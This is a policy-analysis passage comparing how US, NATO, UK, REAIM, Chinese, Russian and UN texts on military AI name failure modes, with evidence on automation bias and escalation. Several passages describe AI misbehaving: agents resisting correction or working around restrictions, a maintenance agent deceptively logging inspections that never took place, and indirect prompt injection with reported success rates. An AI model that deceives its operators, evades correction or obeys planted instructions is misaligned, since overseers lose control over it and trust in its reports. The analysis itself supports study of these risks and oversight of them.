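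Hegseth offers no evidence for the comparison of risks, though it may well be true in some settings. A frigate crew that tracks incoming missiles by hand could be in more danger than a crew with imperfect software. The case is weaker for software that advises on a campaign, because its mistakes could start a fight as well as lose one. Another of the seven projects, Project Grant, aims to move deterrence from "static postures" to "dynamic pressure". Escalation is an obvious worry when a system helps put pressure on a nuclear-armed opponent, but the strategy never mentions it.

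### Testing among the "blockers"

Under the heading "Wartime Approach to Blockers", Hegseth writes that the department must "eliminate blockers to" data sharing, contracting, and "test and evaluation and certification", among other things. Read literally, this means removing obstacles to testing, which would be welcome. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", so testing and certification also appear to be among the policies that cause delay. Hegseth may intend both meanings, since a slow test queue and a long list of required tests can both delay fielding.

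The strategy also sets up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so in principle the board could waive parts of its testing and review process, although the strategy does not mention the directive. The department's AI office must also bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the strategy, which could affect the 2020 principles. Hegseth does not repeal those principles, but he does not restate them either. Under the slogan "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", the strategy's only passage on "Responsible AI" is the one about ideology and lawful use.

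### The dispute with Anthropic

The department's demand for "any lawful use" soon led to a conflict with Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. During contract negotiations in February, the company insisted that the department not use Claude to govern autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. When Anthropic refused to drop these limits, the department designated it a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors, according to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Liang calls the department's actions "unprecedented" and coercive. A legal battle followed and was still under way in June.

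The two former officials each wrote half of that commentary. Vinh Nguyen was the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency (NSA), and Michael Horowitz oversaw emerging capabilities at the Pentagon under President Biden. Nguyen sees two questions in the dispute: who controls a system once it is in service, and what that system may lawfully do. The second raises the further question of whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress should set the limits. Horowitz asks how the United States benefits if it loses the talent and technology of a leading AI company.

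Both questions are about authority, not how a model fails, and would arise even if the model were reliable. But the answers affect failures indirectly, because they determine whether a developer can refuse to supply its model for a task it doubts the model is fit for.

### Reliable, robust, steerable and controllable

NSPM-11 has four "pillars": adoption, adaptation of commercial technology, assurance, and accountability. The assurance pillar requires all AI that the national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines each of these words, which is unusual for this kind of text.

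A reliable system performs as required, without failure, "under given conditions". A robust one maintains a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Robustness is thus a more demanding standard than that of the 2020 principles, which call for tests only within a system's defined uses. For example, a robust radio-transcription program would have to handle an accent its developers never recorded. The definition of robustness implies brittleness as a failure mode, because a brittle system lacks this quality.

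#### Steerability and the wrong objective

Steerability is the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues "a given set of objectives". None of the earlier American texts includes anything like it. Most of them deal with what a system does, whereas this definition also covers what the system is trying to achieve.

It would cover one form of goal misspecification, where a system learns a different objective from the one it was given. Suppose an army trains an agent to find the safest routes for convoys, using simulations in which the safe roads happen to be the paved ones. The agent may learn to look for paved roads instead. In a real war, it would then send trucks down a paved highway even if it was mined. Such an agent isn't steerable, because it doesn't pursue the objective its operators gave it.

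The definition does not help when the given objective is wrong. A ship's captain might tell an agent to keep the number of unidentified contacts on the radar display as low as possible. The agent could then label every doubtful contact a fishing boat. It would still be perfectly steerable, but the crew would not know an attack was approaching.

Nguyen summarises the standard more generously, as requiring AI to be steerable "to the commander's intent". That would cover the radar agent too, since the captain wanted contacts identified, not relabelled. NSPM-11 itself refers only to a "given set of objectives", and this kind of failure occurs when the objectives given to an AI differ from the commander's intent. Goal misspecification counts as implied, on a broader basis than in Directive 3000.09, because the requirement applies to all AI and not just to targeting.

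#### Controllability and loss of control

Controllability means being able to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and "take corrective action as needed". This definition implies loss of control as a failure mode, and it requires more than an off switch. Monitoring outcomes could reveal problems that monitoring operation alone would miss. Corrective action could also include restricting a system or taking over one of its functions.

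The definition sets no time limit. If a program that manages an aircraft's jammers starts blocking a civilian air-traffic frequency, a crew that notices after two minutes can take corrective action, but an airliner may have missed an instruction by then. The definition also doesn't mention that a system might resist correction. An agent that worked around a restriction would plainly fail the standard, but testers might not look for that behaviour unless told to. Nguyen takes the standard to mean that a system must be "severable the moment it goes wrong", but NSPM-11 contains no such wording.

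The memorandum also directs agencies to prioritize research on all four qualities. This is sensible and suggests that the administration doesn't consider the problems solved, even though the memorandum requires every adopted system to have these qualities already.

#### The two texts graded

| Failure mode | January strategy | NSPM-11 | Words that decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Absent | Implied | training on AI's "limitations" in NSPM-11 |
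| Unintended bias | Implied | Absent | "benchmarks for model objectivity" in January |
| Adversarial manipulation | Absent | Named | "adversarial attacks" |
| Brittleness | Absent | Implied | "outside intended operating conditions" |
| Unintended behaviour | Named | Named | "imperfect alignment" in January; "technical malfunctions" in NSPM-11 |
| Loss of control | Absent | Implied | "controllable" |
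| Goal misspecification | Absent | Implied | "a given set of objectives" |
| Escalation | Absent | Absent | none |

NSPM-11 names two failures, malfunctions and attacks, both in its definition of "AI incident response", which covers preparing for, detecting and recovering from them. The term appears nowhere else in the public text, and the memorandum doesn't order anyone to carry out incident response.

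Trump does ban the use of AI to "embed ideological bias", but that again concerns deliberate bias. NSPM-11 neither names nor implies unintended bias, which the 2020 principles, NATO's principles and the US Declaration all name.

Other documents may give more detail. The president ordered a classified annex within 90 days. Within 120 days, the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence were to submit standard methods for testing national security AI and, with the head of the NSA, draw up a joint strategy for managing its risks. The testing methods or the strategy could list failures for testers to look for, so an "absent" in the table is weak evidence that officials don't consider that failure.

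### Who may switch a system off

The most specific danger named in NSPM-11 is that somebody outside the government could stop a military system from working. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system on which US forces depend. Nobody outside the government may materially modify such a system without the government's "knowledge and approval". Nguyen describes this as a ban on "kill switches" and says it must be read in light of the Anthropic dispute. The US government's worry about its own companies is similar to British officials' worry about an American kill switch in technology they buy.

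The fear is reasonable. A company that disapproved of a war could in principle withdraw its model during an operation, endangering troops who relied on it. An enemy who broke into the company's network might do the same.

However, the clause could delay action on a fault that the developer discovers first. Suppose a company learns from its civilian customers that the latest version of its model sometimes swaps the digits in long numbers, including map coordinates. It would normally withdraw the version at once, but on a military system it would have to alert an official and wait. On Nguyen's reading, the company could still disable the model once the government approved. The grammar also allows a stricter reading, in which the government can approve only modifications and no company may ever hold the power to disable a system.

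The clause is about who has control and doesn't address controllability, which is whether anyone has control. The memorandum doesn't connect the two, as it could by requiring agencies to act within a set time when a developer reports a dangerous fault.

Agencies must also end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. Exceptions can last no longer than a year. A company that wants to keep its government business therefore has a reason to hesitate before objecting to a use of its model. The memorandum also orders agencies to bring in models from several vendors, which reduces the harm if any one vendor fails or withdraws.

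### What NSPM-11 replaced

NSPM-11 rescinds National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Biden issued in October 2024. The full title of NSM-25 ends with "Fostering the Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence" (AGORA, *National Security Memorandum on AI*). A separate framework turned NSM-25's aims into rules for agencies.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) campaigns for privacy and for stronger oversight of government AI. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) summarises the framework, and Nguyen describes how the Biden administration handled testing. Comparing these two accounts with NSPM-11 shows the following changes.

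| Risk | Under NSM-25 and its framework | Under NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of rights and privacy | Banned uses, and concrete steps to protect rights | A general duty to respect the Constitution, laws and regulations |
| Harm from high-impact uses | Extra scrutiny and minimum risk-management practices | No separate category |
| Faults in frontier models | Voluntary testing through a civilian standards body | Testing within the national security agencies, with assurance as a term of contracts |
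| Differing rules abroad | Pressure for shared international norms | A strategy for sharing findings about foreign AI with allies |

The greatest loss is the category of high-impact uses, which lets an agency examine a tool that tracks suspects while leaving one that drafts memos mostly alone. NSPM-11 applies the same four adjectives to everything. EPIC's summary deals with rights more than technical faults, so it cannot be used to grade the 2024 texts on failures such as brittleness or automation bias.

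EPIC argues that NSPM-11 "pays lip service" to rights and gives agencies little information about how to protect them. It also objects that the text refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although constitutional protections also cover noncitizens in the United States.

Others see less of a break. Horowitz finds "more continuity than change" in actual policy, and thinks making commanders responsible for the use of AI matches what experts in both parties have argued for years. Jack Shanahan, who helped explain the Pentagon's 2020 principles, sees no "dramatic break" and approves of the emphasis on "testing, steerability, and controllability", according to Breaking Defense. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group ARI, praised the memorandum's attention to testing infrastructure and technical talent. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive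 on AI* (2026) promises both speed and responsible use. By contrast, Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting speed first.

Both sides are partly right because they are looking at different risks. NSPM-11 covers more technical failures than the 2020 principles did, since it names attacks and implies that a system might pursue the wrong objective. EPIC's criticism is much stronger on harm to the people whom AI monitors or misidentifies, because the memorandum replaces specific rules with a general instruction to obey the law.

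Horowitz argues that a policy of accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect checks and balances, and he questions whether anybody trusts this White House to do so. The January strategy gives some support to his doubt about implementation, because its monthly measures track speed and the memorandum's safeguards depend on the same department.

Three days before NSPM-11, Trump also signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for assessing the cyber capabilities of frontier models, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). The order deals more with what capable models could do to others than with how military systems fail their own users.

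### The revision of Directive 3000.09

NSPM-11 gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive on autonomous weapons, and ordered yearly reviews after that. The previous revision had come after more than ten years. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology could be outdated within six months, which is a fair argument for reviewing the directive every year.

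The memorandum gives little detail about what the new directive should contain, except that it should keep up with AI's capabilities and ensure the adoption of systems that "respect the chain of command". That phrase could mean only that a company must not overrule a commander. It could also cover a weapon that ignores an authorised order to stop, in which case the revised directive might finally name that form of loss of control.

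On 24 July, Just Security described the update as still to come. It is uncertain whether the department met the September deadline, and what causes of failure any new text names. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), published on 2 December, covers the new headquarters that will bring the military's drone efforts together and does not mention the directive. This is weak evidence either way, because the article is about organisation and appointments. The command's approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable unmanned systems, and it should begin operating by October 2027.

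Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version, expected an update anyway and was not very worried about it, because he trusts the military to want weapons that work. Commanders who will be near the weapons probably do want that, but a weapon can be reliable enough for its operators and still endanger people they can't see.

Gallego, a Democratic senator, was more concerned. He wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum that a rushed revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also described a danger that the directive's list of enemy countermeasures does not spell out. US forces depend on allies for bases and overflight rights, and an adversary could trick a hastily fielded American weapon into killing local civilians so that the host government expels the Americans. This would require decoys that attract fire to civilians, whereas decoys usually protect the enemy's own equipment.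 An opponent might, for instance, fit a village's delivery vans with transmitters that imitate a hostile radar.

Gallego asked whether the department had assessed this possibility, and whether anyone in the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group was working on civilian harm. He had received no reply when NOTUS spoke to him the following week. He also told NOTUS that taking people out of decisions to kill makes it "easier for you to go to war", a strategic risk that would arise even if the weapons worked perfectly.

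Some outsiders wanted the revision to cover more than weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is itself a weapon system. If the department accepted this, some decision-support programs outside the 2023 directive would have to go through its tests and reviews. It would be difficult to decide which software to exclude, since a map that highlights enemy positions also influences what a commander strikes.

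Congress could settle some of these questions. The defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would require autonomous weapons and military AI to let people intervene or end an action, and to have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. According to Liang, systems would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. Those records could help investigators find a badly chosen objective after a strike, although they would not prevent the strike.

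The bill would also prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban AI from nuclear targeting, but this one would not. Software could still recommend targets, and a leader who accepted the recommendation without question would comply with the law.

The committee's text would also write the directive's existing review process into law. If Congress passes that provision, the Barrier Removal Board will no longer be able to waive the reviews, because it can waive only requirements that are not in statute.

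## The documents compared: what they name and what they omit

The table below grades 18 documents against the same eight failure modes, so readers can tell which omissions are peculiar to one document and which recur in nearly all of them. It leaves out the February 2023 draft of the US Declaration and all the replies that governments sent to the UN in 2025 except China's and Russia's. France, Canada, India and Japan have no rows because their defence strategies have no grades. N stands for named, I for implied and a dash for absent.

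| Document | Automation bias | Unintended bias | Adversarial manipulation | Brittleness | Unintended behaviour | Loss of control | Goal misspecification | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US weapons directive, 2012 | I | – | N | N | N | N | – | – |
| US principles, 2020 | I | N | I | I | N | I | – | – |
| US weapons directive, 2023 | I | N | N | N | N | I | I | – |
| US Political Declaration, 2023 | N | N | I | I | N | I | – | – |
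| US strategy, January 2026 | – | I | – | – | N | – | – | – |
| NSPM-11, June 2026 | I | – | N | I | N | I | I | – |
| NATO strategy, 2021 | I | N | N | I | N | I | – | – |
| NATO strategy, 2024 | – | N | N | I | I | – | – | – |
| REAIM Call to Action, 2023 | I | N | – | – | N | I | – | N |
| REAIM Blueprint, 2024 | I | N | I | – | N | I | – | N |
| REAIM Pathways, 2026 | I | N | N | I | N | N | – | N |
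| UK strategy, 2022 | I | N | N | I | N | N | – | N |
| UK policy statement, 2022 | I | N | I | N | N | I | – | – |
| JSP 936, 2024 | I | N | N | N | N | I | I | – |
| China's position paper, 2021 | – | – | I | – | I | I | – | N |
| China's reply to the UN, 2025 | – | – | – | – | I | I | – | I |
| Russia's reply to the UN, 2025 | – | – | I | I | I | I | – | – |
| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | N | N | N | – | N | N | – | N |
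| **Named** | 2 | 12 | 9 | 4 | 14 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| **Implied** | 11 | 1 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| **Absent** | 5 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 15 | 11 |

A dash is weaker evidence for NATO and NSPM-11, because parts of their texts are not public.

### Common and rare failures

All 18 documents name or imply unintended behaviour, but this is the least informative result in the table because the phrase fits almost any fault. Among the more specific failures, the documents name unintended bias most often. Twelve name it, including every text from 2020 to 2025 except China's and Russia's. Nine documents name adversarial manipulation.

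No document names goal misspecification. The 2023 weapons directive, JSP 936 and NSPM-11 imply it, but each covers only part of the problem, and none warns that a system can fully meet its stated objective and still defeat the purpose behind it.

Four documents name loss of control, but the term doesn't mean the same thing in all of them, and none clearly describes a system that resists an order to stop.

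The next table shows how many documents of each kind name a given failure. The diplomatic texts are the US Declaration, the three REAIM texts, the Chinese and Russian papers, and the UN resolution. The technical rules are JSP 936 and both versions of the weapons directive.

| Failure mode | Diplomatic texts (8) | Strategies, principles and general policy (7) | Technical rules (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
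| Automation bias | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Unintended bias | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Adversarial manipulation | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Brittleness | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Unintended behaviour | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Loss of control | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Goal misspecification | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Escalation | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Britain's 2022 strategy is the only non-diplomatic document that names escalation, and the remedies it proposes are mostly diplomatic. All three sets of technical rules name brittleness, but no diplomatic text does.

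As a result, no document in the table names both escalation and failure in unfamiliar conditions, although a single incident can easily involve both. Suppose engineers train a coastal radar system in calm seas, and during a storm it reports waves as fast attack craft. The navy sends out its patrol boats, and a rival fleet nearby goes on alert. JSP 936 gives testers good reason to try the system in rough weather, but doesn't tell them to ask what a false alarm might provoke. The 2024 Blueprint lists escalation but doesn't mention systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions. Pakistan's reply to the UN, which is not in the table, names both dangers.

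Only two of the documents name automation bias, and both are diplomatic. JSP 936 gives the most detailed remedies for it but never uses the term.

### Deception, rival systems, shared models and lost skills

The eight failure modes all recur in writing on military AI, so the list could miss failures that nearly everyone overlooks. Four others are worth checking for: deception by the AI system, interaction between opposing AI systems, identical failures in forces that use the same model, and the loss of human skill. The 2023 weapons directive, the final US Declaration, the three REAIM texts and NATO's two summaries name none of these four, though a few passages in them and in the other documents come close to naming one.

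A system deceives its users when it gives them false information because doing so serves its objective. For example, a maintenance agent scored on completed inspections might log inspections that never took place. The seven texts discuss deception only as enemies fooling machines with spoofing and decoys, or people using machines to spread disinformation to the public. JSP 936 warns that outputs may mislead operators, but the warning concerns plausible errors. The U.S. Department of Defense requires weapons to give operators "transparent feedback on system status", which helps only if the feedback is true.

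Interactions between opposing AI systems could cause a crisis even if each system works as intended. The 2024 REAIM Blueprint refers to AI's interaction with "the complex dynamics of global and regional conflicts", which could include this risk but doesn't name it. Britain's strategy comes closest to naming it, mentioning systems that interact in unforeseen ways and, separately, "machine-speed escalation". The Defense Innovation Board warned of "AI on AI" interactions in 2019, but none of the later American texts repeats the warning.

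The third failure arises when many forces rely on one model. If an update makes the model mistake a type of fuel truck for a rocket launcher, several allies could make the same mistake on the same day. They might also take each other's reports as independent confirmation. NATO wants "growing interoperability between all AI systems throughout the Alliance" and discusses foundation models, but its summary doesn't mention that forces sharing a model also share its faults. JSP 936 covers failures that spread from one system to the next, which is a different problem. NSPM-11 orders agencies to use several vendors, which would help if the vendors' models fail in different ways.

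The documents treat loss of skill more indirectly than any other failure mode. NATO's 2024 summary expects AI to affect the workforce and suggests retraining and new job roles, which concern the skills people will need to gain. The 2026 REAIM text calls for a familiarisation phase, which teaches staff to use a system but not to manage without it. Britain's strategy does better by calling for ways to keep operating when the AI cannot be trusted, and JSP 936 calls for crews to practise falling back on them. A navigator who has not plotted a course by hand for five years may no longer be able to, and regular practice would reveal that. The British provisions imply that skills can be lost, but neither document states it.

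### Change over time

The American texts are of several kinds, so a change in the number of failures they name may reflect the type of document more than a change in thinking. Only the two versions of the weapons directive can be compared fairly. Each names four failures, but the 2023 version adds unintended bias, which the earlier version did not name, and only implies loss of control, which the earlier version named. The 2023 version also implies goal misspecification, which was absent from the earlier one.

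Across the wider series, bias rose and fell in prominence more than any other failure mode. The 2020 principles and both American texts of 2023 name it, the January 2026 strategy barely implies it, and NSPM-11 neither names nor implies it. The 2020 principles have not been repealed, so the emphasis has changed but not necessarily what testers must do. NSPM-11 is otherwise less of a departure than its two named failures suggest, because it names or implies six of the eight, as many as the 2020 principles. The January strategy names or implies only two.

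Escalation is missing from the documents the United States wrote for itself and from the Declaration it drafted, six texts in all. But the United States also endorsed the REAIM texts of 2023 and 2024, which both name escalation.

The REAIM texts named three failures in 2023, three in 2024 and five in 2026, and no grade fell between one summit and the next. Adversarial manipulation changed most, from absent in 2023 to named in 2026. The grades record whether a failure appears, not how well a text deals with it, so some deletions did not affect them. The 2024 text dropped the earlier reference to operators' limited time, and the 2026 text dropped the nuclear clause.

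### How far the counts depend on the grading

Nearly a third of the cells in the main table are graded "implied", so the results could change a good deal if a reader disagreed with that grade. Of the first two columns below, one counts every "implied" cell as named and the other counts every one as omitted. The last column groups the documents by who issued or drafted them (the United States, NATO, REAIM, Britain, China, Russia and the UN General Assembly), because six of the 18 are American and several others borrow American wording.

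| Failure mode | "Implied" counted as named | "Implied" counted as absent | Issuers that name it at least once, of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended behaviour | 18 | 14 | 5 |
| Loss of control | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Adversarial manipulation | 15 | 9 | 5 |
| Unintended bias | 13 | 12 | 5 |
| Automation bias | 13 | 2 | 2 |
| Brittleness | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| Escalation | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Goal misspecification | 3 | 0 | 0 |

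Unintended behaviour ranks first on every count, though it ties for first in the last column, and goal misspecification always ranks last. The results for automation bias and loss of control depend heavily on what a document must contain to get credit. For example, most governments appear to have considered the risk that operators will trust a system too much if remedies count as evidence, but almost none do if only explicit warnings count.

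Escalation changes little between the first two columns, because documents that deal with it nearly always state it. But in the last column it is level with loss of control. Most texts in the table omit escalation, partly because eight of them are American or NATO texts, none of which names it.

Some of the "named" grades are also doubtful. The five weakest are automation bias in resolution 80/23, loss of control in the 2012 directive and in Britain's strategy, escalation in China's 2021 paper, and unintended behaviour in the January 2026 strategy, where the grade depends on what "imperfect alignment" means. Removing all five would change the order of the second column in only one way: brittleness would move ahead of loss of control, with which it is now tied. The US Declaration would then be the only document graded as naming automation bias.

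A scale that scores remedies higher than warnings would change the main table's ranking more. *Most AI governance doesn't govern* scores 21 governance instruments, not specifically military ones, on 29 kinds of risk. An instrument gets one point for mentioning a risk, two for some provision to reduce it, and three for provisions with enforcement. The average score is 0.64, less than the one point given for a mention. On this scale, JSP 936 would probably score higher than resolution 80/23 for automation bias, although the main table ranks it lower.

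### Earlier content analyses

The closest published analysis to this comparison is *Towards Responsible AI in Defence* (Anand and Deng, 2023), from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). It looked for official AI principles in 193 states and found them in 26. Only the American and British principles were specifically for defence. The other 24 sets were general national principles whose stated scope did not exclude defence.

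Anand and Deng drew up a list of principles from the texts of 11 intergovernmental organisations, including NATO, then used the states' own texts to refine it into a final list of 26. For each state, they recorded which of these it had adopted, either as a separate principle or within the explanation of another. They therefore counted remedies rather than failure modes, so their counts are most comparable to the column that treats "implied" as named.

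Their most common principle, which 25 of the 26 states had adopted, is impartiality, meaning that AI should not create or reinforce unintended bias. Nineteen had adopted security against attack, and 19 had adopted human oversight, judgement or control, which includes being able to deactivate a system. Twelve had adopted resilience, the nearest match for brittleness. It requires testing that a system works in the circumstances in which it is used. The table shows broadly the same pattern, with more explicit attention to bias and attacks than to brittleness.

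The least common principle is redundancy, which only two of 26 states had adopted. Under this principle, people should not be "over-reliant on AI systems" and should be able to carry on if the AI fails, so it covers both automation bias and part of the loss of human skill. Its adoption rate is close to the table's strict count for automation bias, two of 18, but far from the lenient count of 13. The lenient count is higher mostly because the table treats a call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" as implying automation bias, while Anand and Deng place such wording under responsibility, which 18 states had adopted.

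The UNIDIR list has no principle on escalation or badly chosen objectives. The closest entry to escalation is international cooperation to avoid an arms race, which it lists for five states. On objectives, 11 states had adopted a "risk-based approach" that includes making sure people use AI "to achieve the intended goal". Nine states say developers should not build AI with the aim of harming or deceiving humans, but this does not cover a system that learns to deceive without its developer intending it to.

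China is one of the 26 states, and all but one of them had adopted impartiality, so its civilian AI principles very probably include it. Its two papers on military AI, however, neither name nor imply bias.

The study is a limited check on the table. The samples overlap, because both include the American principles of 2020 and the two British texts of 2022. The study also excludes states that have a strategy but no set of principles, and Anand and Deng warn that they may have missed some texts because of translation problems. They published in February 2023, before most of the documents in the table existed.

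Using language models to classify documents allows a much larger sample, but the grades are less reliable. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes how researchers at MIT and CSET, the Georgetown centre behind AGORA, compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. They then used one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to classify more than 950 AGORA documents. Most of these are American and many are civilian, although national security was among the three most covered sectors.

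The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* currently lists security vulnerabilities and attacks among the most widely covered risks, and multi-agent risks among the least covered. Both findings match the military texts, which often mention enemy interference and almost never mention AI systems that provoke each other. Lack of capability or robustness also ranks near the top, which fits the lenient count for brittleness but not the strict one. This is unsurprising, since the model tends to count governance language as coverage. Six documents are also a small sample for choosing a coder. The *Map* describes a systematic validation study as still under way, and its data stop in March 2026, before NSPM-11.

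Other studies examine how governments describe AI in general and do not count failures. CNTR Monitor's *A Global Perspective on New Military Technologies in National Security Strategies* (2024) compares the strategies of twelve countries between 2017 and 2023 and finds that technologies such as AI appear "either as military resources or as threats". A government's own system that fails without enemy action fits neither category well. Schmid, Pham and Ferl (2024) find that Chinese, EU and American policy documents all treat AI as a capability to use for national purposes. The January 2026 strategy closely fits both studies' descriptions because it presents AI as an advantage to seize before rivals do. JSP 936 does not, since most of the failures it lists can occur without enemy action.

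## Evidence on whether the named and omitted failures occur

Omitting a failure mode matters only if the failure occurs. Experiments, incident records or measured rates provide evidence of most of the eight failure modes, including goal misspecification, which none of the 18 documents names. Most of this evidence comes from students, survey volunteers and commercial AI models rather than armed forces' own systems.

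### Automation bias

In 2003, American Patriot air-defence missiles hit friendly aircraft in two accidents, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents to a cascade of machine and human failures. The system's automated tracking and its method of telling friend from foe both failed. The operators' organisation also had an established practice of relying on the automatic settings, so the over-reliance was not just a lapse by individual operators.

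Horowitz and Kahn tested such reliance on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds an AI or a human analyst then made a recommendation, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

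Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. After advice from an AI, the estimated probability of a change was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for people with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. A short introductory course could therefore increase reliance on AI, although the study compared people with different backgrounds rather than training them. Changing an answer is also not always a mistake. Participants got only about half of their practice rounds right, so many had good reason to accept help.

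### Whether training reduces it

The best evidence on training, the remedy that most of the documents prescribe, comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The main results cover only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture.

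| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected right AI advice, as a share of all rounds analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training is a likely reason but say they cannot prove it. Cadets were not randomly assigned to the academy, and the two surveys took place three years apart. The adjusted estimate controls for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI, but not for other traits that lead people to apply to West Point. Background in AI made no significant difference in that analysis, so if training did help, lessons about AI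 may not have been the reason.

The cadets were no better than the civilians at accepting correct advice. Rejecting correct advice can also kill people, and Kahn and colleagues cite the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

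Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description hardly affected how often the civilians changed theirs. The researchers had set the description independently of whether the advice was right, so it was no guide to accuracy in this experiment, although trusting a tested system more is normally sensible. Trained officers may move their trust from the machine to the people who tested it, which helps only if the tests are sound.

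Training probably reduces one kind of automation bias, in which a person accepts wrong advice that they could have checked. The experiment could not measure the other kind, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. It also didn't test anyone during a night shift or a real crisis.

More reliable systems may make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. They also cite a later review which found that the most effective designs make users verify outputs independently. JSP 936's call for other sources of information fits that finding better than a training course does.

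Some of what looks like automation bias may be the result of policy. Early reports said that Israeli operators had only seconds to check targets suggested by the Lavender system. Kahn and colleagues think those reports are probably wrong and say that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. If so, training the operators would not have changed much.

### Adversarial manipulation

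Recent tests of adversarial manipulation mostly involve AI agents built on language models. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email. An agent that summarises captured documents for an intelligence unit would be exposed to this attack because the enemy wrote the documents.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, reported in March 2026 that 464 people had made more than 272,000 such attacks on 13 leading models, and that no model withstood them all. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) describes earlier tests on the company's platform, in which attackers tried agents from ten leading developers and broke every one. Between 15% and 50% of the attacks also worked on other models. This weakens one argument for buying from several vendors, as NSPM-11 requires, because a single attack may work on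 more than one vendor's model.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives results from a public competition in November 2026, in which attackers succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant model and 11.4% against the least resistant. Even at the lower rate, an enemy who kept trying could well succeed. If each attempt were independent, 500 attempts would give a 78% chance of at least one success.

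These attacks all used language, so they provide little evidence on whether a painted pattern or an inflatable tank would fool an image-recognition system. Those tricks are closer to the spoofing and decoys that the US weapons directive lists. Attackers in a competition can also usually see how a model responds and adjust, whereas an enemy who plants a document may never learn how the model responded.

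A user can also easily change a model's behaviour by giving it a false context, though this is misuse rather than enemy manipulation. *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the testing company Vals AI found that about half of commercial models identified military targets as soon as a user asked. Almost all did so once the user said it was for a game.

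### Brittleness

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, report a small example of brittleness. They had language models play a set of Napoleonic wargames, and France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The models seemed to be repeating history instead of making a fresh decision.

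A planning tool with this fault could do well on exercises based on famous campaigns but badly in a war that resembles none of them. League and Dawson connect their result to academic research showing that language models do worse when the usual assumptions of a familiar task change. However, they don't say how many games they ran, and because their example concerns planning, it cannot show how far a vehicle detector's accuracy would fall in snow.

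### Escalation in simulated crises

Concern about computers and escalation is older than language models. A policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, cites a 2021 study that found wargames with heavy computer automation were more likely to lead to nuclear use.

In the best-known early test with language models, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models make decisions for imaginary nations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts that all five showed statistically significant escalation at the start. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most models occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions, sometimes with little warning.

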